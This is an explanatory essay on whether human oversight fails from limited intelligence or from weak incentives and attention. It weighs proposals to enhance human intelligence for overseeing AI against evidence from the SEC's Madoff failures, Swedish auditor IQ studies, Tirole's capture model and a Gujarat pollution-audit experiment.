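# Does Human Oversight Fail for Lack of Intelligence, or Because of Incentives and Attention?

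## The proposal to make overseers smarter, and how to tell what limits them

Oversight means checking what others do and stopping or correcting them when they go wrong. Bank examiners, factory safety inspectors, company auditors and boards of directors are all overseers. AI systems also need overseers who test them, read the code and arguments they produce, and have the power to refuse or withdraw a system. As these systems grow more capable, it is fair to ask how anyone will check work that no human can follow.

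Some people propose improving oversight through human intelligence enhancement, which means raising people's reasoning ability by biological or technical means, such as selecting among embryos or editing genes. Intelligence here means the ability to solve hard reasoning problems, roughly what IQ tests measure. Enhancement makes sense as a remedy if overseers fail because they cannot understand what they are overseeing. But overseers who do understand can still fail because they are tired, because someone pays for a clean report, or because nobody acts on their warnings. The history of banking, industrial safety and auditing offers a good deal of evidence on which of these causes does the most damage.

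### The case for enhancement

The best-known version of the proposal is *Why would making humans smarter help?*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. It is a page on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It concerns alignment, the problem of making an AI system act as its developers or users intend. Yudkowsky and Soares think the problem has a solution, but that present-day humans are nowhere near it and the people working on it cannot tell how near they are. In their view, a researcher who feels sure of a solution today is much like an alchemist who felt sure of turning lead into gold.

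Many AI researchers hope to hand the alignment problem to AI systems. Yudkowsky and Soares object that somebody would then have to judge the result, and that at present there is "no way of checking whether an AI-generated alignment proposal is safe or effective". They therefore propose making human overseers smarter. They suggest that people "one or two steps beyond" Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might notice their own rationalizing and stop expecting clever ideas to work when they will not.

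The plan needs many enhanced researchers working for years or decades, so it cannot outpace AI companies, and Yudkowsky and Soares want those companies to shut down first. They are very uncertain whether enhancement would work, but they rank it as the most promising of several routes that deserve funding.

They want such people mainly to do research. Oversight would extend that work, since telling a sound alignment proposal from an unsound one takes the same skill whether a colleague or a machine wrote it. They don't think intelligence alone would be enough. They say any group tasked with building superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would face principal-agent problems, in which the people doing the work might serve themselves instead of those they work for. They expect to manage this if the people are visibly altruistic from the start, enhancement goes slowly, and the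 institution around them has well-designed incentives. The last condition is demanding, since governments have long tried to design such institutions for banks and factories, with mixed results.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on enhancement and writes online as tsvibt, sets a goal in his *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* of many people seven standard deviations above the mean in cognitive ability, equivalent to an IQ of 205. He estimates that one person in a trillion reaches that level naturally, so probably nobody ever has. He prefers germline engineering, which means growing a child from a cell whose DNA carries many variants associated with high IQ. Existing genetic scores explain a little over 12 percent of the variation in IQ. Benson-Tilsen rounds this down to a ninth and takes the square root, so each standard deviation of selection on the score would raise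 IQ by a third of a standard deviation. Ten standard deviations of selection would therefore raise IQ by about 50 points, which is less than half the distance to the goal for a child of average parents. Biologists also don't yet know how to bring the engineered cell into a state from which a healthy baby can develop, and once they do, the child would still need years to grow up.

In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (HIA is human intelligence amplification), Benson-Tilsen argues that a society with more brainpower would be richer and less strained, and so would have more to spend on "watchdogging AGI development", on institutions that monitor research and on international treaties. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. More fundamentally, he claims that humanity is short of ideas. Nobody knows how to align a powerful AI, or how to persuade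 nearly everyone not to build one for a century, and he thinks solving both problems will take smarter people.

### Does good judgment rise with IQ?

Benson-Tilsen followed this with *HIA and X-risk part 2* (January 2026), in which he deliberately looked for reasons why enhancement might backfire, including many he does not accept. Some of these reasons bear directly on oversight. One is that changing what the public and policymakers care about may depend less on new ideas than on time, legwork and skill at persuasion, not all of which come with IQ. Another is that enhanced people would be harder for everyone else to oversee, because ordinary people would struggle to tell when an enhanced person was mistaken, overconfident or lying.

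A comment on the essay goes further. The commenter estimates that about 11 million people have an IQ above 145 and observes that almost none of them are trying to do anything about the risk that AI poses to human survival. The mathematician Terence Tao is given as an example of someone who isn't. Ten years ago, the commenter says, the explanation could have been that they had never thought about AI, but now strategic competence looks "surprisingly little correlated with" intelligence. If so, enhancing intelligence would do little to relieve humanity's main shortage, which is of strategic competence, and might create harder strategic problems. The commenter is probably Wei Dai, a programmer known for his work in cryptography. Benson-Tilsen's reply asks about the commenter's time in "crypto research", and Dai has written under his own name on the Effective Altruism Forum that humans are "really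 terrible at strategy". Dai does not oppose enhancement. When a questioner on that forum described his preferred plan as pausing AI development and enhancing human intelligence, Dai did not dispute it.

The observation about the 11 million is weak evidence. The head count depends heavily on assumptions, and later estimates in the same thread ranged from 1 million to 7.5 million. A bigger problem is that the observation doesn't compare people above an IQ of 145 with people below it, and almost nobody at any IQ works on AI risk. If one person in ten thousand above 145 worked on it, and one in a million below, almost all the high scorers would still be doing something else, even though they would be a hundred times more likely to work on it. Career choice is also a poor measure of strategic sense, because it depends on salary, taste and honest disagreement about the danger.

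Much the same applies to an anecdote in the online post *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, which reports that top mathematicians are leaving for OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, without having thought about the risk for even five minutes. Great mathematical ability evidently doesn't guarantee that someone will consider the danger. To learn whether it makes them more likely to, someone would have to count the mathematicians who considered the danger and stayed away.

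A reply to Wei Dai's *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025) raises a difficulty that remains despite these doubts. Its writer, who admits to playing devil's advocate for about a quarter of it, finds raw intelligence and good decisions about AI risk "somewhat orthogonal", or largely unrelated. This is another impression, but the writer adds that millions of people are already smarter than the politicians and executives who make the decisions. Structural reasons keep those people from being in charge, and the same reasons would still apply after a few thousand supergeniuses arrived. So a brilliant overseer might see what was wrong and have no power to stop it.

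Benson-Tilsen replied to the comment on his essay by suggesting that strategic competence requires both high intelligence and high levels of other traits that nobody has identified. Under this view, more IQ would greatly help a person who has those traits. The essay also raises the opposite case, in which gains from IQ might be ["Amdahlly gated"](#), or limited, by other skills.

The allusion is to Amdahl's law in computing, under which speeding up one part of a program helps little if the program spends most of its time on other parts. Oversight has a similar structure, which can be quantified.

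### Five steps that multiply

Suppose a relief valve in a chemical plant is stuck. Five things must happen for an inspector to get the plant shut down. The pressure logs must reach the inspector (access). The inspector must look at the page with the odd reading (attention) and realize that the reading means the valve is stuck (understanding). The inspector must then tell someone with authority over the plant (reporting), and that person must shut it down (action). These steps form the oversight chain, and if any one fails, the plant keeps running.

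Give each step a probability, namely the chance that it succeeds when all the earlier steps have succeeded. The chance that oversight stops the problem is then the product of the five:

access × attention × understanding × reporting × action

Perfecting one step can therefore multiply the success rate of oversight by at most 1 divided by that step's current success rate. If understanding already succeeds 80 percent of the time, perfecting it could improve oversight by a factor of at most 1/0.8, or 1.25. If it succeeds 5 percent of the time, the limit is a factor of 20. The binding constraint is the step whose improvement would raise the success rate of oversight most, given how well the other steps work.

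Two imaginary offices show how much the starting point matters. Both have full access to the information, so access is 1. In the distracted office, the staff are capable but rarely look, and they often keep quiet about what they find. In the baffled office, the staff are diligent, honest and powerful, but they can't understand the material.

| | Attention | Understanding | Reporting | Action | Chance of stopping the problem |
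|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distracted office | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.072 |
| with perfect understanding | 0.3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.09 |
| with better attention | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.216 |
| Baffled office | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.036 |
| with everything else perfect | 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| with better understanding | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.36 |

Perfect understanding hardly helps the distracted office, while better attention triples its success. In the baffled office, raising understanding to 0.5 improves the result tenfold, but without that increase, even perfect attention, reporting and action achieve almost nothing. Much of the disagreement over enhancement is about which office AI overseers resemble. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the baffled one, where nobody can judge an alignment proposal however hard they look. The commenter who points to the people in charge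 is describing oversight that fails at the action stage.

The binding constraint can also move. Raise both attention and reporting in the distracted office to 0.9, and its success climbs to 0.39, with action now the weakest step. Perfect understanding would still multiply the result by 1.25. But that now means nearly ten more problems stopped in every hundred, where before the repairs it meant fewer than two. Fixing incentives and attention therefore makes intelligence worth more. (Cost is a separate matter: the weakest step may be so expensive to improve that the money does more good elsewhere.)

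The steps may not be independent, and the model's crudest assumption is that one figure can change without affecting the others. An inspector who understands the plant better may find the logs less dull, read more of them, and write a report that is harder to ignore, so better understanding may help more than the formula predicts. Later steps can also affect earlier ones, since an inspector who expects the manager to bury every report has little reason to look hard. Multiplying averages from separate studies can mislead for a related reason. Suppose attention and reporting are both 0.9 in half of all offices and both 0.1 in the other half. Each average is 0.5, and multiplying them gives 25 percent as the share of problems that get through both steps. The true share is 41 percent, because the offices that do well at one step also do well at the other.

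Training, time and clear documents also improve overseers' understanding without making them more intelligent. The argument for smarter overseers therefore holds only if oversight is limited by poor understanding, and that understanding is limited by a lack of intelligence.

### Changing one thing at a time

To estimate these probabilities, which can't be inferred from a failed bank alone, researchers can change one factor, hold the others fixed, and see whether overseers catch more. If the same auditors visit the same kind of factory and report more violations when only the source of their pay changes, they were already intelligent enough to find them. If the same inspectors carry out the same checks but detect less late in a shift, the cause is probably fatigue or failing attention, since their IQ does not fall during the day. To test intelligence itself, researchers can give people with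 different IQ scores the same task, pay and hours, and compare what they catch.

Such comparisons are most convincing when experimenters assign people to conditions at random. If managers choose, they may put their best people on the new pay scheme, which will make the scheme look more effective than it is. Experimenters can randomly assign pay and working hours but not IQ, and high scorers also differ from low scorers in schooling, health and the jobs they hold. This makes evidence on intelligence less convincing from the start, and a careful study has to compare people who are alike in those other respects.

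A result of "no effect" can also mislead. In the baffled office, tripling attention from 0.3 to 0.9 would raise success from 0.012 to 0.036. A trial with a few dozen cases would very likely miss the difference, and its readers might conclude that attention does not matter, even though it would matter a great deal once understanding improved. An experiment on IQ has the same problem in a workplace where nobody dares to report. A good solution is to vary two factors in the same experiment, so that some people get both improvements, some get one and some get neither.

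### Why inquiries are weaker evidence

Much of what is known about failed oversight comes from official inquiries into disasters. Inquiries often have powers that researchers lack, such as compelling witnesses to testify and firms to hand over documents, and their detail is hard to match. But they provide weaker evidence about causes than a controlled comparison does.

One reason is that an inquiry starts from a failure. It may establish that a regulator was short of staff and too friendly with the firm, but it seldom examines regulators with the same problems that had no disaster. Without that comparison, nobody can say how much either problem raised the risk. Investigators also know the outcome, so they can pick the three papers that mattered out of thousands, and a warning that once lay among routine memos now looks impossible to miss. This effect, which psychologists call hindsight bias,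 tends to make a failure of understanding look like carelessness or cowardice, because the danger seems plain to anyone who has heard the experts explain it.

Witnesses, on the other hand, may overstate how little they understood, because an official who faces blame or prosecution is often safer saying "I did not understand" than "I understood and kept quiet". Also, in many disasters several steps failed together. An inquiry can list them all and recommend a repair for each, but a single case does not show which repair would have been enough by itself.

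Documents written before the event avoid most of these problems. If an inspector correctly described the fault in a dated memo, then someone understood it, whatever anyone claims later, and the failure was in reporting the fault or acting on it. The absence of such a memo proves much less, because people who understand a danger and prefer to ignore it have good reason not to write it down.

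## Overseers who did not understand what they were shown

Bernard Madoff, a New York broker, ran a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with money taken from later ones. He told clients he was trading shares and options for them, but he was not. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US agency that polices financial markets, conducted three examinations and two investigations related to this business and missed the fraud every time. Madoff confessed in December 2008, and senators put the sum stolen at $50 billion or more.

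H. David Kotz, the SEC's Inspector General, whose office investigates the agency, spent the next eight months finding out why. His team interviewed 122 people and searched about 3.7 million emails, most of them written before anyone knew the outcome. *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (Kotz, 2009) summarized the results for the Senate, and they are about the best evidence there is that overseers can have the decisive information and fail to understand it.

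### Sixteen years of complaints

The SEC received six substantive complaints related to Madoff between 1992 and 2008. The first concerned an investment company that promised "100%" safe returns and placed all its customers' money with Madoff. SEC staff suspected the company of being a Ponzi scheme and made sure its customers got their money back. They did not ask whether Madoff had taken the repayment from other clients. They wanted trading records kept by the Depository Trust Company, an independent body, but got them from Madoff.

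Harry Markopolos, an investment analyst, sent the second complaint in 2000 and new versions of it in 2001 and 2005. The last version listed about 30 warning signs and called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely". In 2003 a hedge fund manager pointed out that Madoff's returns had been unrelated to the stock market for over ten years. In 2004 SEC examiners came across emails in which employees of another firm worked out that Madoff must be misreporting his options trades. The options exchanges did not have enough volume for trades of that size, and nobody could imagine who would have taken the other side privately. An anonymous investor wrote in 2005 after withdrawing more than $5 million. A "concerned citizen" wrote in 2006 and again in 2008, adding in the second letter that Madoff kept two sets of records.

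The complaints of 2003 and 2004 led to two examinations, run by different offices. Both teams were inexperienced, and both looked for front-running, or trading for oneself just ahead of a customer's order. A supervisor explained the choice by saying "that was the area of expertise for my crew," according to the law firm Cooley's *Inspector General Concludes Madoff Investigation Bungled*. Neither team knew of the other until Madoff told one of them. Both caught him in contradictions, asked him about them and accepted his answers.

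Markopolos's 2005 complaint led the SEC's enforcement lawyers to investigate Madoff, but they spent most of the investigation on whether he should register as an investment adviser. In May 2006 Madoff told them that his returns came from a perfect "gut feel" for when the market would rise or fall. They believed him, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Madoff's lies weren't scrutinized*. Kotz, who later questioned the lawyers, told the Senate Banking Committee that they had not understood how unusual returns as steady as Madoff's were (*Oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission's Failure*, 2010). None of them had ever investigated a Ponzi scheme.

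Kotz first suspected corruption, because it seemed impossible that so many people could miss so much. He found no evidence that financial or family ties to Madoff had influenced the work, or that senior officials had interfered. Many of the junior staff had worked long hours. When Kotz's team asked the main participants whether they had feared for their careers, they said no, although people rarely admit such fears to an investigator.

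### Where the chain broke

Most of the lapses can be assigned to a step of the oversight chain, though some could reasonably go under two.

| Lapse | Step that failed | Likeliest remedy |
|---|---|---|
| In 1992, staff got the independent records from Madoff himself | Access | Basic fraud training |
| Two offices examined Madoff at once without knowing it | Access | A database that staff fill in and consult |
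| Staff drafted letters asking outsiders for trading data and never sent them | Access | Fraud training and more time |
| Both teams looked only for front-running | Attention | A plan that starts from the complaint |
| Staff believed the "gut feel" story | Understanding | Knowledge of markets |
| Staff heard from outsiders that the expected trades or options were missing, and did not follow up | Understanding | Knowledge of options and of how trades settle |
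| An assistant director did not pass one of those replies to the examiners | Reporting | A rule about sharing evidence |
| A supervisor moved examiners on to the next job when time ran out | Action | Less pressure to complete many examinations |

Only two of these rows are marked "understanding", but ignorance contributed to several of the others. An examiner who knew how Ponzi schemes work would have known to ask for independent records. The staff who left a letter unsent thought the reply would take too long to read, but it would have been very short because there were hardly any trades to report.

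The SEC twice received evidence of Madoff's fraud from outside bodies, but its staff did not understand it. A financial institution that Madoff claimed to use for clearing his trades replied that his account showed no activity for the period in question. NASD, then the brokerage industry's self-regulator, reported that he held no options on a date the enforcement lawyers had asked about. Neither answer led the SEC to the fraud. Madoff said that he traded in Europe, which may have made an empty American account look innocent, and the lawyers drafted a letter to his supposed European trading partners but decided not to send it. Kotz was therefore too optimistic when he agreed with Senator Christopher Dodd that a single phone call or letter to an outside body would have exposed the fraud.

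Staff in the SEC's Boston office did understand Markopolos's complaint. They were impressed by it and wanted an investigation, but Madoff was in New York and the agency was trying to stop its offices from hoarding cases, so Boston passed the complaint on. The head of the Boston office personally emailed the head of the New York office, and Boston later checked that New York had assigned someone. Kotz thinks Boston would probably have caught Madoff if it had kept the case. Nobody can verify that, but the handover shows that when one office passes a warning to another, the second office has to understand it too for the warning to be useful.

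Even a specialist body can fail to act on a clear explanation. In July 2005 the SEC's Fort Worth office sent NASD five pages on why certificates of deposit sold by the Stanford group could not be earning the returns they paid. FINRA, NASD's successor, acknowledged in a report on its own conduct that it did not open a fraud investigation until January 2008.

### Would smarter examiners have caught Madoff?

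Senator Charles Schumer said that catching Madoff required only "an IQ of about 100" and some wish to find out what had happened. Kotz described the enforcement lawyers as very smart, hard-working generalists, but said these qualities were no use to someone who didn't understand options or trading. Neither man had seen test scores, but both impressions suggest that the overseers lacked something other than intelligence.

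The overseers lacked training in how to investigate fraud. Markopolos, a certified fraud examiner, told the senators that trained examiners question the suspect last, after collecting documents from everyone else. Following this rule takes no unusual ability, but even a brilliant lawyer who has never heard it may question the suspect first. The overseers also lacked specialist knowledge of how options trade, how much volume the exchanges handle, and what returns a simple strategy can produce.

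A higher IQ would have helped more with the second. A cleverer lawyer would presumably have learned about options faster, and might have worked through Markopolos's 30 points unaided. But consulting an expert would have been much quicker than raising anyone's intelligence, and the agency already employed people with some of the relevant knowledge. It had an office for international questions, which the enforcement lawyers never consulted about the European trades. Outside professionals also told Kotz that they would have advised the SEC if it had asked.

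Private investors provide a rough comparison. Kotz found numerous firms that had looked at Madoff, without any power to demand documents, and had decided against investing because of the same warning signs that the SEC dismissed. Since these firms had worse access and reached better conclusions, their advantage probably lay in knowing the business, though having money at stake may also have made them look harder. They are also a selected group, since plenty of experienced investors trusted Madoff, including some who were reassured by the SEC's visits. One hedge fund professional had read Markopolos's complaint and concluded that Madoff must be honest, because the SEC would surely have checked.

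Kotz's office drafted dozens of recommendations, including putting people with knowledge of the subject on each team, training examiners in how trades settle, and checking a sample of trades with outsiders whenever someone alleges fraud. The closest any came to selecting for ability was a proposal to test job applicants on practical examination exercises. By then the SEC was reorganizing its enforcement staff into specialist units. Its enforcement director told the senators that the agency had brought 45 actions over Ponzi schemes since January 2009, substantially more than in the same months of 2008. The increase came too early for the new units to have caused it. More likely, the staff were paying attention to Ponzi schemes after Madoff, and the financial crisis was causing more of them to collapse.

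### Auditors with known IQ scores

Swedish data offer a better test of how much intelligence matters than the Madoff case, where nobody measured it. Sweden's armed forces gave psychological tests to nearly all young men at about 18, and some of them later became audit partners, the senior accountants who lead an audit and take responsibility for it. *IQ and Audit Quality* (Kallunki, Kallunki and colleagues, 2019) compared the partners' scores with the quality of their later work. The data covered 407 lead auditors and the accounts they approved between 2000 and 2009, according to Aalto University's *Auditing is about teamwork*.

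Partners with higher scores gave more accurate going-concern opinions, in which an auditor warns readers if there is serious doubt that a company will survive the next year. An auditor can be wrong by warning about a company that survives or by staying silent about one that fails. The accuracy of these opinions is a good measure of judgment because the outcome is known within a year or so. But accuracy depends on willingness to report problems as well as understanding them, since an auditor who sees trouble coming may prefer not to upset the client.

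Higher-scoring partners also earned higher fees. This is harder to interpret, because clients may be paying for something other than better auditing. For example, clever partners may be better negotiators, as three members of the team suggested in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Yes, an Auditor's IQ Score Really Matters* (2015), which described an earlier version of the research.

The last measure was abnormal accruals. Accruals are the part of reported profit that has not yet arrived as cash, such as an invoice that a company expects a customer to pay. Managers have some discretion in estimating them. Researchers estimate a normal level for such a company and treat any excess that raises profit as a sign that managers have inflated the accounts. Of the three measures, this is the closest to the misconduct that auditors are supposed to restrain, and Kallunki and colleagues found only weak evidence that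 a higher IQ helped. The measure is crude, though, because a company may have unusual accruals for honest reasons.

These are only associations, since nobody assigned partners to clients at random. In the earlier version, which covered 367 male partners who audited listed companies, partners with higher scores had larger clients with more foreign operations. Such companies are harder to audit, which would hide some of the benefit of intelligence. They may also have better accounting departments, which would make the benefit look larger than it is.

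Daniel Aobdia's published discussion of the study is titled *Why shouldn't higher IQ audit partners deliver better audits?* (2019). That is a fair question, since auditing involves a great deal of judgment and it would be odd if ability made no difference. The relevant question for enhancement is how much greater ability improves the work of people whom a profession has already selected and trained.

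Selection narrows the range of ability among partners, which makes any effect of ability harder to see. In the earlier sample, 14 percent of partners scored at or below the Swedish population average, and the scores followed a normal curve. The average partner was therefore about 1.1 of the partners' own standard deviations above the population average. That implies an average IQ of about 116 if partners varied as much as everyone else, or about 113 if their standard deviation was 12 points instead of 15. With the narrower spread, a correlation of 0.30 between IQ and audit quality in the general population would appear as about 0.24 among partners, so the narrow range hides some of the effect, but probably not most of it.

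The upper end of the range is a bigger limitation. The highest scorer in a group of 400 people like this one would probably have an IQ of around 150 or 160, while Benson-Tilsen's target for enhancement is 205. The Swedish results suggest that an auditor with an IQ of 125 would do better than one at 105, but they don't show whether the gain continues far above the sample's range.

Swedish auditors also have a lot of room to improve. Tagesson and Öhman (2015), in *To be or not to be*, looked at 2,547 companies that went bankrupt in 2010 and found that their auditors had seldom issued a going-concern warning beforehand. Öhman (2015), in *Revisorers fortlevnadsbedömningar*, a Swedish-language summary of this and a related study, adds that companies often survive after a warning. So auditors, who are well above average in intelligence, are often wrong in both directions. Some bankruptcies are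 surely unforeseeable. But auditors with higher fees were more likely to warn, and so were bigger audit firms. Higher fees may have given auditors more time to look, or the bigger firms may have different habits.

Partners do seem to differ in their habits. According to *Does the Identity of Engagement Partners Matter to the Market?*, partners who have failed to warn or have warned unnecessarily in the past tend to repeat the same kind of error. This could come from temperament. A cautious partner misses fewer warnings but gives more unnecessary ones, whereas a partner with better understanding should make fewer errors of both kinds.

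### Experience, and too much of it

Research on auditors supports what the Madoff case suggests about specialist knowledge. *Heterogeneity in Expertise in a Credence Goods Setting* used data on the four largest audit firms to compare partners who specialize in a client's industry with partners who do not. The specialists' clients were less likely to have to correct their published accounts later, but only where the audit was difficult. That would make sense if non-specialists already understand simple audits well enough. Specialists charged more even for simple audits.

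A research summary from the American Accounting Association also reports that partners with more industry experience produce more accurate financial reporting and lower discretionary (abnormal) accruals. These partners charged new clients less at first because they worked more efficiently, and they did not raise their fees steeply afterwards. Neither study assigned experience at random, and firms may well give their better people more chances to specialize.

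Knowing an industry is different from knowing one client. Jääskö's doctoral thesis, described in the University of Oulu's *Audit partners’ client portfolios and audit quality*, found that specialization and a varied set of clients can both improve audits. New clients take more of a partner's time than continuing ones, and the extra load can lower quality. Yet the thesis also supported regularly rotating the partner in charge. These findings are compatible if partners spend the first year with a client mostly learning, and in later years stop rechecking their assumptions or become friends with the people they audit. An inspectorate that wants experienced staff would then do better to move them among similar sites than to leave them at one.

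### Specialists who misjudged their own market

Specialist knowledge has limits too. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks bought large numbers of mortgages, pooled them and sold investors claims on the payments, a practice called securitization. When US house prices fell, many of these claims lost most of their value. A popular explanation is that the people running this business knew a crash was coming and carried on because their bonuses depended on it.

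Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, tested this by looking at what such people did with their own homes. A manager who expects a crash may keep selling mortgage securities for the bonus, but has good reason not to buy a second house. They took 400 people, mostly vice presidents and managing directors, from the attendance list of a 2006 securitization conference and traced their home purchases and sales through public records. They compared this group with 400 analysts who covered companies outside homebuilding and 400 lawyers who did not practice real estate law. The analysts worked for similar financial firms and their pay had also been rising, which matters because people with large bonuses tend to buy houses whatever they expect prices to do.

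If the managers had foreseen the crash, they should have sold homes before it, or at least avoided buying more. In 2005 they sold about 2.4 homes per 100 homeowners without replacing them, compared with 4.4 for the analysts and 6 for the lawyers. That year they also bought a second home or moved to a more expensive one 12.1 times per 100 homeowners, compared with 7 for the analysts and 8.2 for the lawyers. The gap in purchases between managers and analysts remained large after adjusting for age and for already owning several homes. The gap between managers and lawyers could have been due to chance, with or without the adjustment.

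The gap between managers and analysts was wider in Southern California, where prices rose and fell more sharply than in New York, although the Californian comparison included only 52 people. The managers' property investments also did significantly worse overall than those of either other group. When the bust came, the managers quickly sold the homes they had bought during the boom, which suggests they had expected their high incomes to last.

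Few of these managers were strictly overseers, though some were supposed to judge what they bought on behalf of investors. Their mistake still matters for oversight, because an explanation based on incentives alone requires somebody who knows the truth and has a reason to hide it. Protecting whistleblowers does nothing when nobody has anything to report, and delaying a bonus for five years won't deter a banker who expects house prices to hold up that long.

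Incentives still played a part in the crisis. Cheng and colleagues cite many studies showing that lenders screened risky borrowers less carefully when they could sell the loans. Their own test concerns the housing market as a whole. The managers were not risky borrowers themselves, and they could have known that particular loans were bad while expecting house prices in general to keep rising. The economists also could not see whether a manager had bet against housing in some other way, though such bets were difficult and expensive.

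Pay may have shaped the beliefs as well. Someone who earns a living from mortgages has good reason not to dwell on the possibility of a crash, and the study can't distinguish that from an honest error or from a crash that nobody could have predicted. It also has no IQ scores. In a preliminary draft, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2012) found that real estate lawyers had done better with their own homes than the securitization managers. Those lawyers also get more work during housing booms, so a financial interest in rising prices does not by itself explain why the managers did worse.

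## Overseers who were rewarded for not finding problems

Most of the securitization managers who bought houses in 2005 had no warning to suppress. Other overseers see a problem, or could find it with a day's work, but are better off leaving it out of their reports. Economists call these overseers captured, meaning they serve the interests of the people they oversee. Money or the hope of a job can capture an overseer. Some are captured without either, because they have come to share the industry's outlook.

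### The price of silence

The economist Jean Tirole published the standard model of this problem in 1986. In the model, a principal, perhaps a legislature, wants to know something about an agent, perhaps a factory. The principal lacks the time and expertise to find out, so it employs a supervisor, who sometimes finds hard evidence and sometimes finds nothing. The supervisor cannot forge evidence but can hide it and claim to have found nothing, and the principal cannot tell the difference. The agent may be willing to pay the supervisor to hide what it finds.

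*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) applied this model to the regulation of a monopoly and added the realistic assumption that an agent making covert payments has to spend more than a dollar to give the supervisor a dollar's worth of benefit. A bribe exposes both sides to prosecution, and an official would rather have cash than the same sum in entertainment.

Call that cost *k*, and let *S* be what the agent gains if the supervisor keeps quiet. The agent will spend at most *S*, so the supervisor can receive at most *S*/*k*. Let *R* be the extra income the supervisor gets from the principal for handing over the evidence. The supervisor stays silent if

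*S* / *k* > *R*

because some side payment then leaves both of them better off than an honest report would. If *R* is larger, the agent cannot afford to match it.

Suppose a factory saves $100,000 when an inspector overlooks a broken filter, and secretly paying the inspector a dollar costs the factory $2.50. The first row of the table shows what happens if the inspector gets $10,000 for reporting the filter. Each of the other rows changes one thing.

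| | Factory's gain from silence | Cost of passing on $1 | Most the inspector can receive | Reward for reporting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $100,000 | $2.50 | $40,000 | $10,000 | Silence |
| Larger reward | $100,000 | $2.50 | $40,000 | $45,000 | Report |
| Side payments harder to make | $100,000 | $12.50 | $8,000 | $10,000 | Report |
| Less at stake | $20,000 | $2.50 | $8,000 | $10,000 | Report |

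Random checks also work. Suppose a second inspector revisits one factory in five, and an inspector caught hiding a problem loses $200,000 in future income. Hiding a problem then costs the first inspector $40,000 on average, plus the $10,000 reward, which is more than the factory can offer.

The supervisor's intelligence does not appear in the condition. It could affect the chance of finding evidence in the first place, which Laffont and Tirole treat as fixed by the agency's budget. Imagine replacing an inspector who notices 40 percent of broken filters with one who notices 80 percent. With the $45,000 reward, the principal hears about twice as many. With the $10,000 reward, the principal still hears about none of them, and the inspector has twice as many silences to sell. A cleverer inspector might also find cheaper ways to take the money. If intelligent people are better at cooperating,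 as some experiments suggest, they may be better at colluding too. (A cleverer principal is another matter, since someone has to design the rewards and notice a suspicious run of clean reports.)

Laffont and Tirole also found that preventing capture makes the monopoly less efficient, even when nobody pays a bribe. In their model, the legislature protects itself partly by giving the monopoly weaker incentives to cut costs, so that the firm has less profit to protect by hiding information. The public also can't count on rival interest groups to cancel each other out. The supervisor is already rewarded for telling the truth, so consumers who want it told have nothing to buy from the supervisor, while groups that benefit from the legislature's ignorance do.

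Laffont and Tirole considered cash bribes to regulators possible but uncommon. They thought regulators were more likely to be influenced by the hope of a later job in the industry, by friendships there, or by the wish for a quiet life without public criticism from the industry. Laffont and Tirole quote J. Ronald Fox, a former US assistant secretary of defense, as saying that a military officer who is too strict with the contractors he manages "might be damaging his opportunity for a second career".

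*Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to include an agent who pays the supervisor to stop looking. This leaves no hidden evidence to discover later. An investigator would see a supervisor who didn't pay attention, and might recommend more training.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best test of these ideas is an experiment that randomly changed the incentives of working auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, which regulates about 20,000 plants, and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

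Since 1996 Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the air and water, and sends the results to the plant and the regulator. Under the original rules, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The High Court, which designed the scheme, tried to keep auditors honest. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. The auditors were also qualified, as each team of four needed degrees in environmental engineering, chemical engineering, chemistry and biology.

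Yet the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the economists that the audits were unreliable. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out, so many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

In terms of Tirole's model, *k* was close to 1, because a plant could legally reward a lenient auditor by rehiring the firm instead of paying a bribe.

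The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. For two years, 240 of them continued under the old system, and the other 233 had a new one with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
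- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched these repeat readings. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors there did not know this might happen, so the economists could compare the auditors' reports with what was coming out of the chimneys.

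The auditors' reports were largely made up. For suspended particles, a harmful air pollutant, auditors under the old system reported 93 percent of plants as within the legal limit, but 59 percent of the colleges' readings were above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' figures were just below the limit, at 75 to 100 percent of it, compared with 19 percent of the colleges'. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors reported. Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down a figure just under the limit was cheaper than measuring and documenting a very low one.

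Across all pollutants, 29 percent of readings under the old system falsely showed compliance. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent.

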